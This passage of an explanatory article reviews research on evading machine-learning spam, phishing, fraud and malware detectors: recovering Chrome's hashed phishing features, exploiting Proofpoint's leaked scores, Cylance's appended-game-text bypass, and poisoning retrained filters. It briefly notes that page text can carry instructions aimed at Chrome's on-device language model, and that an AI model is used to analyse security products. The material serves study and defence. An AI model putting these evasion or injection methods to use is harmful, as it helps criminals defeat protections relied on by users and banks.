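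Even the attacker with limited knowledge still knew which keywords the detector counted, which was a large part of the secret, and had 100 files from the same collection as the detector's own data. A real attacker would probably have to guess the features and find files elsewhere. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) notes that attackers are unlikely to learn a trained model's exact parameters in practice, and treats full knowledge as a worst case for comparison.

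### Attackers who know only the features

Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, simulated an attacker who knew even less. The attacker knew the number, type and range of the features, but not the training data or the kind of classifier, and could send 1,000 queries that returned only verdicts. The researchers tried two attack strategies on ten datasets, including one of spam.

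In one strategy, the attacker randomly varied inputs that had already passed, kept the variations that also passed, and blended them into 2,000 attacks. In the other, the attacker used the queries to train a linear substitute for the classifier and checked each attack against it before sending it. Against linear classifiers, the blended attacks passed 97.7% of the time on average, and those checked against the substitute passed 91.2%.

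These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the attacks were only lists of feature values. An attack on the spam filter didn't have to contain an advertisement, or even correspond to an email that someone could write. On three of the datasets, at least 98% of the random variations passed during the exploration stage, so the attacker hardly needed to learn anything. On one of those three, the substitute classified only 42% of the original data correctly, yet 99% of the attacks passed.

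The spam results depended heavily on the type of classifier. The blended attacks passed a linear filter 93% of the time and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, 99% of the time. They passed a single decision tree only 8% of the time, and the substitute raised this only to 11%. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) explains that this tree relied on a few key features, which random changes mostly missed. A spammer who could read the tree would know which features to change, so keeping it secret may have helped the defender a great deal. The experiment doesn't measure how much, because it included no attacker with full knowledge of the model.

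They also attacked models they had trained on Google's cloud prediction service, without knowing what kind of model Google used. On the spam data, the substitute was right only 48% of the time, but every attack based on it passed. This is good evidence that an attacker can find something a classifier will accept without having an accurate copy of it, but weaker evidence that a spammer could get a particular message through.

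### Four levels of knowledge in bank fraud

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) required attacks to be real payments. They had two sets of transactions from a large banking group, each covering more than 50,000 customers. The data contained no known frauds, so they worked with bank staff to create realistic ones. They then simulated a criminal who had taken over customers' accounts and wanted to send money out.

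The criminal could freely choose only the amount and time of each payment. Many of the detectors' features summarised a customer's history, such as the average payment over 30 days, and the criminal couldn't set these directly. Carminati and colleagues therefore had the criminal generate possible payments, run each through a substitute detector, and send only those it didn't flag. To do this, the criminal needed about a month of the victim's past payments, which malware on the victim's device could collect.

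They compared criminals with four levels of knowledge. The first had only an older set of the bank's transactions. The second knew the detector's training data, the third knew how it computed its features, and the fourth knew everything. The table gives results for attempts to make 20 payments of €2,500 from each victim's account. The first number is the share of payments that got past the detector, and the second is the share of victims for whom the detector caught the attack.

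| Criminal's knowledge | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older transactions only | 63% / 93% | 85% / 44% | 100% / 0% |
| Training data | 57% / 95% | 89% / 38% | 99% / 1% |
| Features | 65% / 92% | 88% / 40% | 100% / 1% |
| Everything | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Partial knowledge made almost no difference. Against the random forest, the criminal with the detector's own training data did slightly worse than the one with old data. Full knowledge helped far more, because the criminal could run an exact copy of the detector and send only payments that were certain to pass. This attack would therefore reach the 100% in the last row against any detector that leaked completely.

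But full knowledge didn't always bring in more money. In another version, with up to five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 victims, the least informed criminal got €8.1 million past the random forest, and the fully informed one got €7.7 million. The fully informed criminal sent fewer payments because the exact copy ruled out more of them. However, the random forest caught the least informed criminal's attack on 68% of victims and the fully informed criminal's on none. The €8.1 million includes payments from victims for whom the detector had caught another payment, so a bank that froze an account after the first alarm would have lost less.

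This is the strongest experimental support for keeping a fraud model secret. Someone who steals through a bank account can go to prison, so a high chance of detection is a serious deterrent. Carminati and colleagues thought this risk made the attack a poor choice for real criminals.

The choice of detector mattered at least as much as secrecy. Even against the least informed criminal, logistic regression was almost useless, and so was Banksealer, a system in use at the bank, when the payments were €2,500. Banksealer passed 95% of those payments and caught the attack on only 6% of victims. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a criminal could evade a bank's fraud analysis by imitating customers' normal behaviour.

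Carminati and colleagues also found a case where attacks that fooled one model mostly failed against another. They trained a neural network and a random forest on the same transactions and features, then used a standard gradient method to alter frauds until the neural network passed them. This worked on 99.3% of the frauds, but only 16.1% of the altered ones got past the random forest. So a substitute of the wrong type can be a poor guide to the target, even when it shares the target's data and features. The attack also changed the averages directly, which a criminal outside the bank couldn't do.

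The detectors in all these experiments are older than the ones banks use today. More recent work starts from what a fraudster can find out. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) argues that earlier research mostly adapted existing attacks to payment fraud, and proposes a threat model specifically for credit cards. Its attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, so it doesn't need the detector's weights.

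### What real offenders do

Spammers were using good words before researchers measured how well they worked. Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers were trying to add good words and use fewer bad ones, but his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Wittel and Wu found that most spammers of the time disguised words so that the filter wouldn't recognise them, for instance by splitting them with spaces, rather than attacking its statistics. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a cleverer method only when the gain exceeded the effort.

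Later evidence supports this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and the entries in a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify any real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors and argues that the most practical attacks on them are simple blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

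This evidence is limited because defenders usually see the finished message or page, not how it was made. A spam email tuned on a substitute model may look just like one rewritten by hand. An attacker can also approximate the gradient method without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might instead make random changes and keep the best ones. Gradients make the search more efficient by showing which changes matter most.

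If offenders mostly make blind changes, they are managing without the information that hiding the model keeps from them. Critics of secrecy can take this as a sign that hiding the weights protects little. Defenders can reply that offenders may work blindly because the models are hidden, and that some would use the weights if they could download them. Attacks on hidden filters can't settle this disagreement, because they don't show what the same people would do with a published filter.

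## Deployed filters that researchers learned and evaded

In most of the experiments so far, researchers attacked filters they had trained themselves. Researchers have also learned and evaded filters that the public or paying customers relied on. Google's phishing filter ran on users' computers, Proofpoint's spam filter included its scores in email headers, and Cylance sold its malware detector as a product researchers could study. The research on Google's filter is the most detailed.

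### Google's phishing filter

A phishing page imitates a bank or other trusted site to collect people's passwords. Google's Safe Browsing service keeps a list of known phishing pages, and Chrome blocks any page on it. A new page won't be on the list yet, so Chrome also uses a classifier that examines the page itself. This classifier ran on the user's machine, so anyone with Chrome could inspect it.

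In 2016 Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, took it apart. They worked from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and used a debugger to watch the program score a page. The classifier was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules:

$$x = w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i \prod_j v_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

The first weight, $w_1$, is a constant. Each of the other rules has a weight $w_i$ and between one and four features, whose values $v_{ij}$ range from 0 to 1. Because the values are multiplied together, a rule affects the score only if the page has all of its features. For example, a rule might raise the score of pages that have both a password box and a particular word in their address.

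If the score was below 0.5, Chrome displayed the page. If it was 0.5 or higher, Chrome sent the page's address to Google's servers, which could examine the page more thoroughly and made the final decision. A phisher could therefore avoid the servers' check by keeping the page's score below 0.5 on the victim's machine.

### Why hashing didn't hide the features

Liang and colleagues could copy the weights from the computer's memory. The 1,009 features were harder to read because Chrome stored only their SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows how to reverse it. When a user opened a page, Chrome hashed the page's phrases and addresses and looked for matches in its list, so it never had to store the original text.

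But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list. If the toy filter stored only the hash of "meeting", a spammer could find the word by hashing each word in a dictionary until one matched. Attackers recover passwords from stolen hashes the same way.

The time this takes depends on how many plausible guesses there are. Suppose a computer hashes a million guesses a second and the language has 100,000 words. It can try every word in a tenth of a second and every pair in under three hours, but every combination of five words would take about 300 billion years. Guessing the phrases in Google's filter, which were up to five words long, can take far less time because almost all five-word combinations are nonsense that no web page contains. A collection of real text 100 million words long has at most 500 million sequences of one to five words, and the same computer can hash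 them all in under nine minutes.

Liang and colleagues used both real text and blind guessing.

| Source of guesses | Features recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 top-level domain names | 69 | 5 minutes |
| Over 30,000 addresses of old phishing pages | 171 | 4 minutes |
| Over 2 million other web addresses | 403 | 20 minutes |
| Text in seven languages | 292 | 8.8 hours |
| Combinations of Western letters | 281 | 16 hours |
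| Combinations of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters | 40 | 5 minutes |

Many features turned up in more than one search. After removing duplicates and adding 14 features that they had read directly from the code, Liang and colleagues knew 815 of the 1,009 features. This gave them 1,807 complete rules and parts of another 196, leaving 127 that they couldn't read. They had a smaller share of the most important rules in full, with 66 of the 100 that counted most strongly towards a phishing verdict and 77 of the 100 that counted most strongly against one.

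A filter's features are more vulnerable to this kind of attack than a long random password, because they have to appear on real pages and so can't be random. Liang and colleagues argued that making Google's code harder to follow would only slow an attacker down, since the filter has to run on a machine the attacker controls and can observe. They considered protecting client-side classifiers an open problem.

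### Evading the phishing filter

The researchers then took the 100 latest phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection, and either added features that lowered the score or removed features that raised it. Either method got all 100 pages past the then-current version of Chrome. When they added only features of the page's structure, they needed an average of 2.2 per page and never more than six. When they added only phrases, they needed an average of 3.7 and at most 17.

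One page that imitated Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986. Adding six phrases reduced the score to 0.2784, which was low enough to evade the filter. On the filter's underlying scale, $x$ fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, an average of about 1.25 per phrase. Removing four suspicious phrases instead reduced the score to 0.4591, which was also low enough.

These results measure only whether the pages got past the filter. Google's developers had argued that disguising a phishing page would be difficult, because the page must still work and look like the site it imitates. Liang and colleagues replied that a phisher could make added text invisible to the visitor. But a follow-up study, *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2020), reproduced one of the altered pages and pointed out that it was obviously fake.

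The 2016 paper reports no response from Google. When Lei and colleagues examined a 2019 version of Chromium, the filter still had 2,130 rules and relied on hashing. They took their guesses from real phishing and legitimate sites and recovered 878 of the 995 hashed features in about 12 hours. The earlier team had recovered 801 in about 26 hours.

The researchers also tested how much this knowledge helped. They started with 3,000 phishing sites, but the filter flagged only 305, so nearly 90% got through unaltered. Using three levels of knowledge, the researchers then altered the 305 flagged pages without changing how they looked or worked. They tried some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender.

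| What the attacker knew | Pages that passed Google's filter | Average features changed | Pages that also passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rules and their weights | 305 of 305 | 1.3 | 0 of 32 |
| Most rules but no weights | 305 of 305 | 6.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Only the score of each attempt | 305 of 305 | about 5 for 298 pages, over 500 changes for the other 7 | 26 of 32 |

Attackers who knew the weights needed fewer changes but succeeded equally often. Hiding the rules could still help, because even the least informed attacker needed a score for every attempt. Lei and colleagues got those scores by modifying their own copy of the browser. A filter on Google's servers that returned only verdicts would have been harder to attack in this way.

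The attacker with the most knowledge did worst against TrafficLight. This attacker had the weights of Google's filter and could make one or two changes that exploited its quirks, but those changes didn't affect TrafficLight. The less informed attackers changed more of the page and happened to remove more of what TrafficLight detected. A phisher who expects victims to use several security products may therefore gain less from one leaked model than the results against Google's filter suggest. But the comparison covers only 32 pages, because TrafficLight missed the other 273 before they were altered.

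Lei and colleagues also proposed a defence, which compares the structure of each new page with that of phishing pages the filter has recently caught. It detected all 915 altered pages in their test. It wouldn't help if the phisher altered the page before first using it, because there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

### How Chrome detects phishing now

Google has since replaced the model these researchers studied. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues tracked the filter from 2019 to 2023 in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024). In September 2020 they found a new model with a threshold sent from Google's servers rather than fixed at 0.5. Google set the threshold at about 0.9, later lowered it to 0.2, and then returned it to 0.5. By 2022 Chrome had added a second model that judged a page by its appearance.

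In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues tested Chrome's phishing filter on 300 phishing pages, and it failed to score 34% of them. They present this as a weakness that real attackers have used. But the most common reason was that Chrome failed to load the model, so many of these pages may have got through by accident. In February 2021, they reported that the filter was missing most phishing pages, and Google agreed and said it was working on improvements.

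Their paper also states that Chrome shows a warning whenever one of its on-device models scores a page above the threshold. Chromium developer Daniel Rubery corrected this in September 2025 in *How visual model in client-side detection works?*, a discussion started by Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025). According to Rubery, neither model can produce a warning on its own. He explained that the models take little compute and flag pages readily, and that Google's servers, which have more information, then determine whether to warn the user.

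In the same discussion, Hoang Nguyen Dai, an outsider who had built a copy of Chromium, could still read both models' scores and the visual model's thresholds. The visual scores were hard to interpret. They stayed below their thresholds even for a close copy of a Bank of America page, and Rubery didn't know what the categories behind them represented. An attacker with this model would have its scores but no readable rules like those Liang and colleagues recovered, though the attacker could still change a page and see whether the scores went down.

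Chromium's source code shows that the phishing model is a file on the user's disk, and that Google's server can make the browser delete a bad one. Google can therefore replace a model that attackers have learned, but attackers can read the replacement too.

In May 2025 Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, to the checks Chrome runs on the user's machine. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that when a page shows certain signs of a scam, Chrome gives its contents to the model, which extracts information such as the page's apparent purpose. Chrome then sends the results to Safe Browsing for a final verdict. It does this only for people who have chosen Enhanced Protection, a setting that shares more data with Google.

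Bawa and colleagues ran the model on the device so that it could check pages that Google's crawlers can miss. The average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so the crawlers may never visit it. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and show the scam only to real visitors. Bawa and colleagues acknowledged that the model brought new risks, including text on a page written to give it instructions.

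Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a similar arrangement on Android, where Chrome detects a possible scam from the page's appearance and leaves the decision to Safe Browsing. In October 2026 Google moved more of the work to its servers, including the Gemini page checks, and Chrome now has a milder warning for less certain detections, according to Rijo's *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (2026).

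Moving a model to a server hides it much better than hashing did, but the server can examine only what the browser sends it. According to an earlier post on the Chromium Blog, Chrome checked pages on the user's device by comparing their colours with those of phishing pages, and by default sent no images to Google, to preserve privacy. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* now says that even standard protection sends a small set of visual features, while Enhanced Protection also sends the addresses of pages and samples of their content. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, called the October changes better protection but more intrusive. An operator that wants to hide its model from attackers may have to collect more data from ordinary users.

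A hybrid design also keeps part of the weakness from 2016. If the on-device part of the filter doesn't flag a page, the servers may not examine it closely. An attacker can study the on-device part offline, but can't see what else might lead Google to the page.

Many scam pages get through with no sign that anyone has studied the filter. *ReDence* (2026) tested Safe Browsing in Chrome 150 and three other tools. Together, the four caught 61.2% of 934 sites built to steal login details, but only 17.4% of 3,108 other scam sites. Pourmohamad and colleagues found a similar gap in April 2023, when Chrome blocked none of 70 test phishing sites that didn't immediately show a login form. A scammer may gain more by choosing a kind of scam that filters often miss than by learning the filters' weights.

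### Proofpoint's leaked scores

Proofpoint's filter ran on the mail systems of the organisations it protected, so outsiders didn't have a copy to examine. But it wrote several scores into each email's header, the technical information that travels with a message and most people never see. Under some configurations, an email to an address that didn't exist bounced back to the sender with this header attached. A spammer could therefore send a message to such an address and read its scores.

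Researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security used such scores to train a substitute model, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They compared the scores and chose one called "mlxlogscore", which ranged from about 1 to 999 and was related to the filter's scores for both spam and phishing. They trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email. By studying this model, they found words that raised or lowered the score, and used them to write malicious emails that got past the real system. As with the toy filter, scores revealed far more than verdicts would have, up to almost ten bits of information per message instead of one.

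MITRE, which runs the main public catalogue of software flaws, listed this one as CVE-2019-20634 in March 2020. According to its record, anyone who collected the scores could build a copy of the model and write emails that scored better. The record rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected every version of its Email Protection product but disputed how much it mattered. The table compares each part of the reply with the two public records.

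| Proofpoint's reply | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| The score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam | PromptRiskDB reports that emails designed around it still got past the live system |
| Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes | neither record tests this |
| A newer engine updates in real time and scores separately for each recipient, so this method doesn't work on it, and the vast majority of customers use it | neither record tests this |
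| Customers can reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it causes a bounce that reveals the scores | neither record tests it, but without the bounce a sender loses this source of scores |
| Customers can remove the header without making the filter less effective | neither record tests this |
| The engine detects only spam, not viruses or malware, and other Proofpoint products are unaffected | MITRE's record names only Email Protection |
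| The severity is 3.7, or low | MITRE's record gives the same score |

A substitute model can still help an attacker if it copies the interim score instead of the score that triggers blocking, as long as the two tend to move in the same direction. The researchers chose the interim score for that reason.

The standard formula behind the low severity score of 3.7 rates three kinds of harm, and both Proofpoint and MITRE entered a small loss of confidentiality and no other harm. The score therefore covers the leak of information about the filter but not the harm a phishing email might do after getting through. Proofpoint's own rating also records that a working exploit existed and that the report was confirmed.

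Proofpoint's argument about updates is harder to judge because the company doesn't say how much each update changes. Updating rules every five minutes could quickly make a copied model useless, or it could leave how the model scores most words unchanged. The company's claim about the newer engine is more persuasive in principle, because scores collected from one recipient might not apply to another, but nobody can say how much the scores differ without an outside test.

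Removing the header is the simplest fix, but it would inconvenience some customers, who Proofpoint says mainly use it to see how the filter has scored their mail. An administrator trying to find out why the filter blocked an invoice, for example, would want the same scores that helped the researchers.

### Cylance's malware detector

The third case involves malware rather than spam or fraud. Cylance, then part of BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to decide whether a file was safe. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it had studied the product's engine and found that the engine gave special treatment to files associated with a certain video game. The researchers copied text from the game's program file and added it to the end of malicious files, which the product then often classified as safe.

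Adding text from a game to a malicious program to evade Cylance's detector is similar to adding "meeting" to a spam message. The added text didn't change what the program did, so an attacker could leave the harmful part as it was. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, suggests that Cylance had trained the detector to allow the game because the detector kept blocking it by mistake.

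Skylight's bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files it tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its internal tests. Both numbers appear in CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. CERT doesn't explain the difference, and the two companies may have used different files. It concluded that "either way, attacker effort to find a successful bypass would be low". If the bypass works on half of all files, an attacker with several malicious programs needs only a few attempts to get one past the filter.

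SC Media reported that the method worked on all ten leading malicious programs of May 2019, though Cylance objected to Skylight calling it "universal". According to SecurityWeek, Cylance prepared an update but played down the impact.

Cylance said it had fixed the problem by adding checks for tampering, changing the model so that it could detect when some features had too much influence, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. It distributed the update automatically on 21 July, three days after Skylight's announcement. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight reported that the method still worked on the home edition at the time of writing, and said it couldn't check the business edition.

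CERT expected the update to stop the particular text Skylight had used from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought attackers could "almost certainly" still use the remaining features to fool the detector. It based this on attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder. It recommended that customers also use other kinds of protection.

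Skylight published without warning Cylance first, which Loeb called irresponsible. But Skylight withheld the name of the game, so an attacker who read the announcement would still have had to repeat some of the work.

### What each kind of leak gives away

The attacks differed in how easily they could be detected. Liang and colleagues could study Google's filter on their own machines without sending Google any test pages, so limits on queries would have made no difference. Anyone with a copy of Cylance's product could do the same, even though Cylance, unlike Google, hadn't published the source code of the surrounding program. The Proofpoint attack required sending real emails to customers, many of them to nonexistent addresses, and an alert administrator could have noticed them.

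The operators also had different ways to respond. A mail provider can stop showing scores without changing the rest of the filter. Google couldn't withdraw the models already on its users' computers, so it had to replace them or move the decision elsewhere. Cylance could update its customers' copies within days, but an attacker with a copy could start studying the new version immediately.

Secrecy still limited the researchers somewhat. When Lei and colleagues looked for phishing detectors to attack, only Google's was suitable, because the others were unavailable or didn't produce a score they could read. Published attacks are also a biased sample, because researchers choose systems they can access and are less likely to write a paper about a filter they failed to understand. The three successes therefore don't show how often such attempts succeed.

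The researchers' results show that a capable team could learn enough about each of these systems to get past it. They don't show that criminals have done the same. Liang's team, Silent Break and Skylight could spend weeks on a filter for a publication, while a phisher might just put up another page instead. The results also don't measure stolen passwords or infected computers.

The need for skilled work may become less of a barrier in future. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes using an AI model to analyse the detection rules and models inside an installed security product. If this becomes routine, more criminals will be able to take apart the filters on their own machines, and operators will have a stronger reason to keep important decisions on a server.

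## How long knowledge of a filter stays useful

A leak matters much less if the operator can change the filter before attackers make much use of what they know. Some attackers are slow to use that knowledge, and others never do.

### One public rule over seventeen months

In 2005 SpamAssassin's developers were arguing about how long a rule stayed useful once spammers could read it. Justin Mason answered on jmason.ie by tracking one rule through the project's archive of mail from January 2004 to May 2005.

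The rule checked the MIME boundary, a string that separates the parts of an email, such as the text and an attachment. The sender's software generates it, and the recipient doesn't normally see it. One boundary format appeared in 17.46% of the project's spam and in none of its legitimate mail.

A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it entered the project's public code the next day. The share of spam it caught held roughly steady for four months, which suggests that spammers were not reading the code and reacting to it. That share declined a little more after the developers included the rule in a release in mid-September, but the rule was still catching a good portion of spam the following May.

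Mason thought this was partly because spammers used pirated software, which didn't get updates. He also thought few spammers would bother to react, because SpamAssassin's users were a minor target compared with AOL's customers. If he was right about that, the same rule might have failed much sooner at AOL, even if AOL had kept it secret.

Mason says he picked this rule to show that certain types of very successful rule can last. It is a favourable case because spammers needed new software rather than new wording to evade it. The rule lasted far longer than those Loren Wilton had seen fail within a day of being posted on the mailing list. The slow decline may not have been a reaction to the rule, since spammers replace their software for other reasons. Without a similar rule that stayed secret, nobody can tell how much longer this one would have lasted if it had been secret.

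### Retraining on the attack

An operator has to rewrite a rule by hand but can retrain a statistical filter on the messages that got past it. Suppose "meeting" appears in 10% of legitimate mail and 4.5% of spam. Naive Bayes gives it a weight of log(4.5/10), or −0.8, as in the toy filter. If spammers add the word until it appears in 10% of spam too, retraining raises its weight to zero. At 20% the weight is +0.7, and "meeting" counts against every message that contains it, including legitimate ones.

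Lowd and Meek tested retraining on their two Hotmail filters. They split 10,000 recent messages in half. In the first half, they disguised each spam by adding good words, chosen at random from a list of 1,000, until the filter passed it. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the spam as it was. They added this half to the original 500,000 training messages, retrained the filters and tested them on the second half. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked when the spam in the second half also contained good words.

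| Filter | How the attacker found the words | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | cheaper query method | 62.52% less | 0.02% more |
| Naive Bayes | costlier query method | 87.22% less | 1.38% more |
| Maximum entropy | cheaper query method | 99.76% less | 0.30% more |
| Maximum entropy | costlier query method | 99.94% less | 0.15% less |

Retraining removed almost all of the attack's effect and slightly improved the filters' performance on ordinary spam. The maximum entropy filter had suffered more from the attack but recovered just as well, so it depends more on frequent retraining.

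The result is somewhat optimistic. Lowd and Meek had 5,000 new messages and 500,000 old ones, so they duplicated the new messages to give them more weight. They tried up to 100 copies and kept the number that worked best on the test data. An operator can't tune a filter this way, because the mail it will have to classify hasn't arrived yet.

More importantly, their simulated spammer used words from the same list in both halves, whereas a real spammer could find new ones. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can do this. Against the maximum entropy filter, the method that needed fewer queries used about 4,300, which would take 71 minutes at one query a second. If an operator retrained once a night, a spammer could find new words every day before the next retraining.

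Bulk spammers reveal their new words by using them, and the more they send, the more examples the operator gets. But a criminal who sends a hundred carefully chosen messages barely changes how often any word appears in spam, so the words that help those messages get past the filter may work just as well after retraining.

### Waiting for labels

Retraining also requires someone to label the new examples. An email user can report spam as soon as it arrives, but a company may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) studied this delay with data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. They replayed nine weeks of payments and let each week's model use only labels from at least two weeks earlier, roughly the delay they had seen in practice.

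In most weeks the data contained between 38 and 103 frauds, but the eighth week contained 235, of which 206 came from one coordinated attack using small payments. Over the whole period, a periodically retrained model caught 4.1 percentage points more of the fraud than a model that was never retrained. The retrained model caught 9.2 points more of the attack, but still missed much of it because its latest training data predated it.

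A delay like this favours the fraudster. In the earlier example, learning a filter cost $300 and the knowledge earned $50 a day, so a two-week wait for labels would leave the fraudster $400 ahead before the operator could start retraining.

Tan and colleagues caught more of the attack without waiting for labels by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, each customer's recent payments and asking it whether the new one looked risky. Claude caught 38.4 percentage points more of the attack than the unchanging model did, although nobody had trained it on this company's frauds. On a separate group of high-value frauds, Claude did worse than the unchanging model until the researchers added rules derived from Claude's earlier mistakes. The paper gives only differences between models, so it's unclear what share of the attack any of them caught.

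The labels are also incomplete, because a company eventually hears about most fraud it allowed but never sees what would have happened to a payment it blocked. It can therefore tell more easily when fraudsters have got round a rule than when the rule has come to stop mostly honest customers.

### How often operators update

*When to Retrain* (2026) reports that most teams rely on rough habits. They retrain every night, when an alarm goes off, or when somebody notices a problem. The old model keeps making decisions while the new one trains.

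Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, updates part of its system much faster. One of its models uses about 60 features to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a bot, and Cloudflare regenerates the file that lists these features every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) says frequent updates are critical because "bad actors change their tactics quickly".

The explanation appears in Cloudflare's account of a failure on 18 November 2025. A database change doubled the size of the file, which pushed it past a limit of 200 features and crashed the software on Cloudflare's network. Many websites were unavailable for about three hours, in Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on observations from outside Cloudflare, reports that sites failed and recovered as machines loaded a new file every five minutes, sometimes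 bad and sometimes good. Some customers used an older version of the software, which didn't crash but scored every visitor as a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people.

Fast updates leave less time to catch such mistakes, and they don't necessarily make an attacker's knowledge useless. An update can change the list of features without replacing the existing weights, and even a full retraining may leave many weights much the same. Proofpoint's five-minute updates may also leave some of an attacker's knowledge useful.

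Amazon's system adjusts more directly to what fraudsters have learned. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a program that combines the scores of several fraud detectors and adjusts how much each one counts whenever it receives a newly labelled order. They observed that fraudsters "poke" at a system to find holes, and that fraudulent orders then tend to gather just below the line at which the company would investigate. FraudFox therefore gives orders near that line more influence on the next update:

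$$\gamma = \beta e^{-\alpha D}$$

Here $\gamma$ is an order's influence, $D$ is its distance from the line, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that Amazon can tune. If both settings are 1, a fraudulent order at the line counts about seven times as much as one two units away. The system also gives less weight to older orders. Butler and colleagues report lower losses since Amazon began using the system, but they don't report how long fraudsters take to find the new line.

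Other systems change more slowly. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a system that helps an online retailer manage risk and starts retraining when a seven-day average of its performance falls by 5%. In one example, this happened on day 32, and performance took about a week to recover. Because the trigger is an average, a new kind of fraud can continue for several days before retraining starts.

*ChequeMark* (2026) presents a model for catching fraudulent business deposits, which did not yet have a retraining system. The paper recommends a semi-automated process in which the institution approves each retraining, and warns that retraining too often can make a model worse. A bank that has to justify every new model may therefore be unable to retrain as often as Cloudflare, even if fraudsters change tactics quickly.

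An operator may be able to notice a change before the labels arrive. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, note that phishing detectors slowly become obsolete as phishing methods change. They propose measuring how much each new sample differs from earlier samples of the class the detector assigned it. Many unusual samples would suggest that the detector needs retraining.

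These publications contain much more information about how fast operators update than about how fast offenders adapt. The Coinbase attack shows that a new pattern can appear and do most of its damage within a week, but not that the attackers had learned anything about Coinbase's model.

### How retraining lets attackers in

Attackers can poison a filter that learns from new mail, because it also learns from the mail they send. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied this on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its users received.

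In one attack, the attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary. The organisation correctly labels them as spam, and after the next retraining the filter treats every word in them as more suspicious. With 10,000 training messages, 101 such emails made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. If they turned it off, all the spam would get through.

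Lowd and Meek's defence is to retrain the filter on spam full of "good words", which are words common in legitimate mail. This stops those words from helping spammers, but it also stops them from protecting legitimate mail. Secrecy gives little protection here, because the attacker needs a dictionary, not the filter's weights.

The second attack blocks one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words, 300 attack emails changed how the filter classified 60% of the targeted messages.

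The dictionary attack is conspicuous, since 204 attack emails contained over six times as many words as all the original mail. Nelson and colleagues greatly reduced its effect by testing how each message would affect the filter and leaving out any that made it much worse. But these tests take time, and an operator in a hurry to retrain may be tempted to skip them.

### Personal filters

Because retraining doesn't give a filter a replaceable key, some designers have looked for a secret that can differ between users or installations.

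Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, wanted each person to have a filter trained on their own mail. He received a lot of email about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so he called the word "a kind of password for sending mail to me". His filter estimated, for each word, the probability $p_i$ that a message containing it was spam. It then combined the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5:

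$$P(\text{spam}) = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

The word probabilities ran from 0.01 to 0.99, so a word at 0.01 exactly cancelled one at 0.99. Graham describes a spam that got through his filter by luck because it mentioned several programming languages and Morris, the name of a friend. Most people's filters would have treated those words as neutral and probably blocked the message.

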